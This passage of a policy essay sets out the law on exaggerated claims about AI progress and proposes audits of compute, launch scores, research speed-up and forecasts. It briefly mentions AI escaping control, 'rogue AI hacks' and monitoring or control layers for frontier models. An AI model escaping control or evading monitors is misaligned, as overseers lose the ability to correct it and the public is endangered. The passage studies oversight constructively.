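Estimates from Epoch AI and METR also reach officials, often in the same documents as the executives' claims. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in training compute, and the second, from February 2026, used METR's seven-month doubling time.

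*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison with von der Leyen's speech, because it addressed the same institution seven months later. The report, written for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, draws on about 300 sources, including METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's data on prices and benchmark scores. It concludes that AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, will plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. It also describes what current models do badly, such as running a small vending machine business, and presents its reasoning clearly enough that readers can identify any step they dispute.

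The report recommends that the European Commission's president order a full study of how Europe should prepare for AGI. Two of its 11 authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Maksym Andriushchenko, also sit on the Commission's scientific panel. This gives them a direct way to bring the report's figures to officials, though it doesn't prove that any official has acted on those figures.

The same report also shows how a claim can gain authority through repetition. In the introduction, Negele and colleagues quote von der Leyen's "already next year" and the AI Continent plan as signs that governments, industry and experts increasingly assume AGI may arrive soon. That accurately describes what officials were saying, but the Commission had justified von der Leyen's remark by citing Amodei, Huang and Altman. Her remark is therefore not independent evidence for the three executives' claims.

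Negele and colleagues avoid this mistake because they go on to examine forecasts, compute, data and algorithms themselves, but someone who reads only their first page might make it.

Independent figures, like executives' claims, can be distorted when people repeat them. Many people still mistake METR's time horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone. Anyone who suspects a mistake can check METR's published method and data, but the senators who heard that "experts project" 20% unemployment could not do the same, because Amodei had never published a calculation that led to the figure.

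## Which laws already apply to false claims about AI progress?

The United States and the European Union both have laws against false statements made for particular purposes, such as selling shares, selling a product or reporting to a regulator. Neither has a law against being wrong about how fast AI is improving. The legal risk of a claim therefore depends on its audience and purpose, as well as on whether it is true.

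A false statement about what a model can do could break both securities law, which protects investors, and consumer law. A false figure for how much of a company's work AI does falls mainly under securities law. European law requires developers to report their training compute to regulators, but not to the public. Dated forecasts carry the least legal risk of the four kinds of claim, because an honest forecast can turn out wrong.

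### Misleading an investor

The main American rule is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to statements made in connection with buying or selling a security. It forbids untrue statements of material fact, as well as leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something else the speaker said misleading.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court later said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. A 10% chance that a company's profits will double can therefore matter more than a guaranteed 1% rise.

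In 2024 the Court added that silence alone doesn't violate this part of Rule 10b-5, but a half-truth can. So OpenAI could keep GPT-4's training compute secret without breaking this part of the rule, but giving investors a false figure would have been risky. A company that says AI writes 90% of its code could be telling a half-truth if it doesn't mention that the count includes scripts it ran once and threw away.

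Courts treat some statements as puffery, meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Altman's "there is no wall" would very probably count as puffery, and his comparison of GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" might. OpenAI's statement that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath would not, since it gives a number and names the test. Unfortunately, a claim with no quantity, threshold or date is hard to take to court for the same reasons it is hard to check.

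Rule 10b-5 also requires intent or recklessness, although the SEC can pursue negligence under parts of another statute. Private plaintiffs must have bought or sold the security, so a student who chose a different degree because of Zuckerberg's forecast about engineers would have no claim under the rule.

### How the law protects forecasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995 with a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code, an investor who sues over a forecast can lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without those warnings, the investor can lose by failing to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

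The first defence covers a spoken forecast only if the speaker says that it is forward-looking and that results might differ materially, and then directs listeners to a written document with the details. Executives do this on calls with investors but rarely on podcasts. The second defence was more useful to Zuckerberg when he told Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI engineer in 2025. An investor would have had to prove that Zuckerberg knew the forecast was false.

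The safe harbour has limits that matter for AI companies:

- It covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Altman and Amodei made their 2025 forecasts, so it didn't cover them.
- It excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, such as the one Anthropic was preparing in September 2026.
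- It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act.
- A company loses it for statements about its own business for three years after certain fraud orders.

Private companies can still use a similar doctrine developed by courts, called "bespeaks caution", under which sufficient warnings can protect a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that public companies can use it too, but that the speaker generally must not have intended to deceive.

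The statute's definition of a forward-looking statement may also exclude some predictions about AI. It lists things like projected revenue, management's plans for the company's products and the assumptions behind them. "We will release an AI engineer next year" fits easily, but "Someone will build AGI next year" may not, because it isn't about the company.

Such a prediction is still an opinion if the safe harbour doesn't cover it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court was interpreting the law on share offerings, but lower courts have applied its reasoning more widely. A chief executive who sincerely expects AGI in 2027 and has some basis for it is unlikely to be liable, even if the date turns out to be wrong.

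The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast. This statute would not have required Musk to explain a change in his predicted date for AI smarter than any person.

### The SEC's AI-washing cases

AI washing means misleading investors or customers about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024, the SEC announced its first cases under that name, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. It said both had advertised AI that they didn't have or weren't using as described (SEC, 2024). *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, argues that the SEC is applying its usual fraud theories to a new kind of company. The table lists the survey's main cases and adds Rimar, an adviser that BCLP covers.

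| Company, year of charges | What it said | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It didn't have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison in a related criminal case |
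| Rimar, 2024 | It used AI for automated trading | The claims were misleading | $250,000 and $60,000 penalties for two individuals, one of whom also repaid $213,611 |
| Nate, 2025 | Its app completed purchases with AI and no human help | Contractors entered orders by hand | Founder pleaded not guilty; no verdict or penalty as of June 2026 |

Delphia, Global Predictions and the Rimar defendants settled without admitting or denying the findings. The two advisers' penalties in March 2024 totaled $400,000, which would be negligible for a frontier developer.

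Nate is the most useful case for AI start-ups because the company was privately held. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes how Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly raised over $42 million by using false claims about AI to sell the company's stock. Securities fraud law applies to private companies too, because their shares are securities.

Saniger allegedly told investors that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The Justice Department alleges that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent" and that he restricted access to an internal dashboard that displayed it. If that is right, investigators could compare his claims with the dashboard's figures from the time. Nobody can make that comparison for a forecast about, say, 2027, because the data don't exist yet.

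That is why all five cases concern present facts. Delphia's claim was partly about the future, since the company promised to spot companies "about to make it big". But the SEC only had to show that Delphia lacked the technology, so it didn't have to wait to see which companies succeeded.

Claims about an unfinished product can still be claims about present facts. The truck maker Nikola paid $125 million in 2021 after its founder gave investors the impression that it had reached milestones it hadn't. Quinn Emanuel describes a promotional video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. The founder also used tweets and media appearances, so making claims informally doesn't protect a company. An AI company that staged a demonstration of an agent working alone, with a person secretly helping, would be in a similar position.

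None of the companies in the table trains frontier models. The SEC also hasn't brought many large cases of any kind lately. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC took 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline. One case announced around the end of that year involved an alleged fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrency, which took $12.5 million from over 300 investors, according to Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026). Because that case concerns a scam, it is weak evidence of how the SEC would treat a real AI developer that exaggerated.

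The SEC is also watching companies that actually develop AI. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that it was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and circular deals, in which companies invest in their own customers. The interview suggests the agency is more interested in money and risk than in benchmark scores or the date of AGI.

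### What an advertiser must be able to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal consumer law against deceptive business practices. It expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the company needs at least that much. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

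The FTC's case against Workado resembles a dispute about a benchmark, where a score that holds for one kind of task can mislead customers who have another kind in mind. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Random guessing would get about 50% on an even mix of human and AI writing. The tool's underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but Workado also sold it for blog posts and other text.

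Workado settled without paying a fine. The FTC's order required it to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, keep its evidence and notify customers. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, but it can seek civil penalties if the company then breaks the order.

Llama 4's LMArena rank raises a similar issue. Meta earned it with an experimental version, so developers were choosing a model partly on a different model's score. Whether this broke the law would depend on details such as what Meta disclosed and how developers understood it. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 is a weaker case, since the company announced it months before anyone could buy the model and mentioned the heavy use of computing power.

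The FTC has a much weaker case when an executive discusses the future of AI in an interview. The statement may not be advertising, and the US Constitution protects opinions on public questions more strongly than sales claims. The FTC's case is stronger if the company repeats the statement on a page where it sells subscriptions.

### Training compute in Europe

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws with a requirement tied directly to computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already passed that threshold in 2023. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

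The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and supply it if the Commission's AI Office asks. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Grok 4.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect or misleading information. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

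The public sees little of this information. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets and needn't publish the FLOP figures. Officials could therefore know exactly how much compute a model used while everyone else relied on estimates from chips and training time. A developer could be fined heavily for a false figure in the documentation, but stating the same figure in a speech wouldn't break these rules.

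They also don't cover claims about the industry as a whole. Suleyman's trillion-fold figure isn't about any model Microsoft has to report, and Musk's claim that AI hardware was growing tenfold a year isn't about a reportable model either.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California comes closest to regulating what AI companies say in public. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars frontier developers from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage them. It also bars developers with over $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety rules.

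The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. An AI would have to help with weapons of mass destruction, commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control, and thereby contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. A false claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon could therefore break the rule, but one about how well it writes contracts could not.

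On paper, the ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one, because exaggeration can be just as misleading. But it exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". This is stricter than the usual treatment of opinions in securities law, where an honest but poorly reasoned opinion often escapes liability. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise executives to say less about risk.

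Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is 1,500 times as much. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing this penalty.

SB 53 also uses training compute to determine which models it covers, but its threshold is ten times higher than Europe's. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, the ban would not cover false statements about those models' risks, even if the models were among the most capable in the world. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider, among other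 things, whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

The law doesn't require developers to publish the compute figure. Their public transparency reports must list basics such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to publish ordinary benchmark scores or the share of their code that AI writes.

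*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't apply to the OpenAI hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener thought the narrower approach had been a mistake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened an investigation into the incident at Hugging Face and sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit could clarify what a frontier developer may say about safety, but it doesn't concern exaggerated claims about progress.

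New York will soon have a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align it with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A National Law Review summary of the earlier version describes a ban on knowingly false statements in documents produced under the act, which would not cover interviews or social media posts. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

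### Three sentences from one executive

Suppose the head of a private AI company is raising money from investors and selling a coding assistant. On stage, the executive says, "Our model scored 90%. AI writes 90% of our code. AGI will arrive next year."

The facts are less impressive. The model reached 90% on a programming benchmark only with 50 tries at each problem, and the version on sale scores 70%. AI writes 90% of the company's code counting throwaway scripts, but only 60% of the code in its products. The executive sincerely expects AGI next year, though most of the company's researchers expect it later.

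| Law | "Our model scored 90%" | "AI writes 90% of our code" | "AGI will arrive next year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Exposed | Exposed | Slightly exposed |
| US consumer law (FTC) | Exposed | Exposed if it helps sell the assistant | Very unlikely to apply |
| EU AI Act | Only if the company gives regulators the same misleading score | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered, because the benchmark doesn't measure catastrophic risk | Not covered | Not covered, unless tied to catastrophic risk from the company's own frontier models |

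The first sentence is the easiest to challenge, because investors and customers would both want to know that the product scores 70%, and the company's own test records would prove that it does. The executive could answer that the 90% score was real, but quoting it without mentioning the 50 attempts can still be a half-truth. The result under SB 53 would change if the benchmark measured how well a model refuses to help with biological weapons and the company used the score to claim that its model was safe.

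The second sentence resembles Saniger's alleged claims about automation, but the case would be harder to win, because Nate's automation rate was allegedly close to zero, while this company can get to 90% with one way of counting. A court would ask what investors understood by "our code" and whether the difference between 60% and 90% mattered to them. Consumer law might apply too, because a company that sells a coding assistant is also advertising it when it says how much code the assistant writes.

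The third sentence makes the boldest claim but carries the least legal risk, because the executive believes it, "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and nobody could have proved the claim false when it was made. The statutory safe harbour doesn't protect a private company, but the executive may not need it. The main risk is that the company's researchers disagreed with the executive. If the executive had told investors that the company's own research supported a forecast of next year, leaving out the researchers' later dates could make the forecast misleading.

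Claims about the present have much less of this protection. If a company said "We have built AGI," investors could ask for the evidence. Altman first forecast a research intern, then announced that OpenAI had one. The announcement was a claim about the present, so it could be checked against OpenAI's own records.

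## What checks should governments require?

Outsiders can compare a company's claims with its internal records only if the company gives them access, or if a court or regulator demands the records after something has gone wrong. Governments could make these checks routine. AI companies already keep most of the necessary records, so the harder questions are who should see them and how much the public should learn.

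### What is on the table

The United States has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have ever found a model to be weaker or stronger than its maker said.

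On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

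Many people inside the industry want more than that. In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require every frontier developer to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator to review them publicly.

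Amodei's November outline goes further, as Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside every lab with roughly an employee's access. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve its successors, and some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry. He suggests waiting 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, as Parekh notes.

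Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but that may not be enough to pass such a law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans might cooperate. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than any federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points.

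All these proposals mainly address the dangers of AI, and none was designed to check executives' public claims. But an evaluator who measures how capable a model is, or how much AI speeds up research, also produces the figures needed to check those claims.

High figures impress investors, but they may lead a safety regulator to impose delays. A law could use these opposing incentives by requiring a company to give both audiences the same figure. If the company tells investors that AI has tripled its research speed, it should have to include that figure in its risk report or explain the difference.

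The right check depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Who checks | Access needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Government auditors | Confidential logs of chips and training runs, invoices, power bills | A few auditors, since companies already keep the records |
| What a model can do | A public testing institute or licensed nonprofit | The version on sale, with the settings used at launch | One or more staff weeks per model, plus the price of running it |
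| Research speed-up | Evaluators inside the company | Internal test scores, compute figures, interviews with staff | About 27 staff weeks per assessment |
| Dated forecasts | A statistics office or university | Public statements and officials' notes | Part of one person's time |

Only the third cost is based on a full example. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 550 staff weeks a year, or about 12 full-time people. At $300,000 each, that is $3.6 million, which is trivial for this industry. It would be harder to find 12 qualified people who don't already work at an AI company.

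### Computing power

For computing power, a government should ask each frontier developer for a confidential account of all its chips. A list of training runs isn't enough, because the company could simply leave one out. A full account has to balance:

chip-hours available = training + experiments + serving customers + idle time

An auditor can check the left side without relying on the developer. Nvidia knows how many chips it delivered, cloud providers know how many they rented out, and satellite images show when a data center's buildings and cooling equipment appeared.

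Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s for a year, or about 4.4 billion chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would take about 700 million of those hours at 40% utilisation. To hide the run, the company would have to lie about how it used 16% of its computing power. If it claimed to have been serving customers, the auditor could check that claim against the amount of text it billed them for. The same record of chip-hours would also expose a company that claimed a run it never did.

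Power bills provide a second check. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the same run would need about 410 megawatts for 100 days. Governments couldn't tell from the bills whether the power went to training or to serving customers, but they could calculate the most computing the site could have done.

Companies would mostly game this check through how they define training computation. One might leave out failed attempts, or the computation a larger model used to produce the training data, to stay below a legal threshold such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP. The reporting form should have a separate line for each stage of training, for generated data and for the number format the chips used, so that an auditor could calculate the total under any definition.

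The public doesn't need the exact figures. It would still be a great improvement if the government published only whether each developer's largest training run fell between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP or in the next band up. The top of each band is ten times the bottom, whereas the top of the range for Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimates is almost a thousand times the bottom.

A legal right to see the records matters because a company can withdraw voluntary access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

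### Launch scores

When a company announces a benchmark score, it should have to disclose a few facts beside it:

- the exact model version, and whether customers can use it
- the computing power spent on each question, the number of attempts and how the company combined them
- the tools and other software around the model
- the version of the question set, its size, and who had seen the questions or answers beforehand

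That would have prevented most of the confusion over o3's FrontierMath score and Llama 4's ranking. It would take almost no effort, because the people who ran the test already know the answers.

An outside tester should then repeat the test, once with the launch settings and once with the settings an ordinary customer gets. The tester should buy access through an ordinary account. Otherwise, a company could quietly send the tester's questions to a better version.

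A company can also train its model on published questions, or on others very like them. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month and private question sets under strict access controls, run by organisations outside the frontier labs. Good private questions are expensive, though, and a small set gives an imprecise score. For a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

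1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A model that scores 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 680 questions. A public institute with 100 private questions could detect a model that is far worse than advertised, but it couldn't determine whether one model is 2 points ahead of another. That limit is acceptable because customers have little reason to care about a 2-point difference.

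Testers will sometimes need to examine more than the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors from dozens of organisations, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of developers' safety and security claims. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of a system. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 seems sufficient for an ordinary benchmark score, since a company would have more reason to attempt deception on the scale AAL-4 guards against if it were hiding a dangerous model than if it were inflating a score by a few points.

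Brundage has also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. As Fortune (2026) put it, AVERI doesn't want AI companies to grade their own homework. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers might demand audits even if governments don't. That could work well for launch scores, because customers are buying the product being tested. They have much less reason to pay for an audit of how fast a developer's research is progressing.

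Outside testing before release is feasible. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

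### Research speed-up

METR's assessment at Anthropic is the best available example of how to check a research speed-up, though it shows how uncertain the answer can be even with unusual access. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal test scores, training compute, headcount and figures on AI use. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

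METR then guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast as before. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, AI alone would have made it 1.24 times as fast, and at its higher figure of 3, 2.6 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

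Amodei's proposed limit on the pace of the industry would depend on measurements like these. A regulator that capped progress at 1.5 times its historical rate could find that a company had broken the limit under one method of analysis but had complied under another. The waiting period has a milder version of this problem, because someone must decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one.

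Companies could report several figures, each of which tells an evaluator something the others don't.

| Figure | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code changes made without human steering | Count instructions in the logs | Staff can write one very long instruction, or let AI split an easy change into ten |
| Staff time saved | Give a new tool to random teams first and compare their output | Staff may spend the time on work of little value |
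| Progress per unit of compute | Compare the FLOP needed to reach the same score now and a year ago | A model that learned from a larger one may look cheap to train |
| Date when most staff could first use each model | Company records | A small team may have had it for months |

If a company needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score last year and needs only 2.5 × 10²⁴ now, its methods have become four times as efficient. If efficiency normally triples each year, the company's methods are improving ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26, times as fast as usual. This is the most informative of the four figures, but companies will be most reluctant to share it because it reveals how far ahead they are.

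A single headline number would be much easier to report but far less useful. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes done mostly by AI doubled in five months, yet the company found no significant acceleration of its research. A regulator who saw only the first figure would have expected a dramatic change. At Anthropic, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR's estimate for the whole company was about 2 times. Brinsa points out that these two figures measure different things.

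A better-designed survey might not solve this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, as well as its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Companies should also have to report a range. Anthropic's public risk report of August said the speed-up from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have pictured a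 figure well below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Sarma and colleagues want developers to track the automation of AI research in a standard format. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to report alone, since each might suffer for publishing figures that its rivals keep private, so they suggest that the industry or the government coordinate the reporting. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. One of their examples, AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, would work well because anyone can test the systems by giving them such a project. Another, AI substantially automating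 more than 50% of AI research, doesn't specify what the 50% is a share of, a flaw it shares with Altman's measure of the economy's tasks.

### Forecasts

Governments can't verify a forecast in advance, but they can show where their own forecasts come from. Whenever an official makes a public prediction about AI, the official's department should publish the sources its staff used. Staff should record these sources while drafting the speech rather than look for support afterwards, as the European Commission may have done for von der Leyen's remark.

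The register should also list each source's financial interests and anything unusual about how it was made. For example, Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but their own report discloses that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under human direction and with human fact-checking. This doesn't make the report wrong, but a reader comparing its forecasts with those of the same three companies would want to know.

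A second rule would require official documents that quote a company's forecast to cite independent evidence beside it. A document that quoted Amodei's forecast for 2027 might add the survey in which researchers' median forecast was 2047, explain that the two forecasts define the milestone differently, and give METR's latest results. Officials could satisfy the rule by picking one weak source that suits them, so a scientific panel should keep a short list of evidence that every such document must address.

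Finally, a statistics office or university should score old forecasts. It should choose them by a written rule, such as taking every dated statement about AI by the heads of the ten largest developers and by witnesses before a legislature, including critics. Some people will become vaguer once they know they will be scored. The scorers can discourage this by publishing how many of each person's forecasts were too vague to grade.

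### Secrets, security and independence

Companies say that some of these records would help their competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish argued that the details redacted from METR's report could show other labs how to go faster. Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits have some reason to share this concern, because publishing such details might speed up AI research everywhere.

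But Anthropic currently decides which of those details METR may publish. The terms have improved. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto the whole of a lighter review published in October, although it removed nothing. In November, METR had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Next, a government official with access to the full text should settle disputes over redactions. Most secrets lose their value over time, so the law could also require the redacted text to be published after, say, two years.

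Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors would then offer opaque judgments of their own. Her argument is convincing for that risk but much weaker for claims about training compute or benchmark scores, which already have units of measurement. Claims about research speed-up are somewhere in between, so governments should start by auditing compute and benchmark claims and treat early speed-up audits as experiments.

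Every outsider with access is another target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the data with the company that owns it. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices so they could study its records without taking copies.

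This makes evaluators more dependent on their hosts. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of its assessment team declined a job offer from Anthropic; METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. AVERI isn't entirely separate from the industry either, since its $7.5 million in funding includes money from employees of AI companies.

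So far, evaluators don't seem to have been captured by the companies they assess. METR publicly said in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. But METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Evaluators shouldn't have to weigh that risk, so the law should grant them the right of access, a regulator should choose the evaluator, and all developers should pay into a common fund. Evaluators should also have to wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have assessed. This would shrink an already small pool of candidates, so the pay would have to be good.

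Public bodies have few staff too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal to make testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mandatory before each release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time. The institute suggests that government-run testing might be faster than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

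Governments could let a company release its model on time but require it to label its launch scores "not independently checked" until the tester has finished checking them. The tester could also pick claims at random. If a company exaggerates four claims in a year and the tester checks a random quarter of all claims, the chance of catching at least one exaggeration is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

Free speech protections limit what American laws can do. A law that fined Musk for a bad forecast would be unwise and very probably unconstitutional. Requiring a company to state plain facts about a product it sells is much safer legally, and so is a rule about what officials write in their own documents. None of the checks proposed here requires anyone to get permission before speaking.

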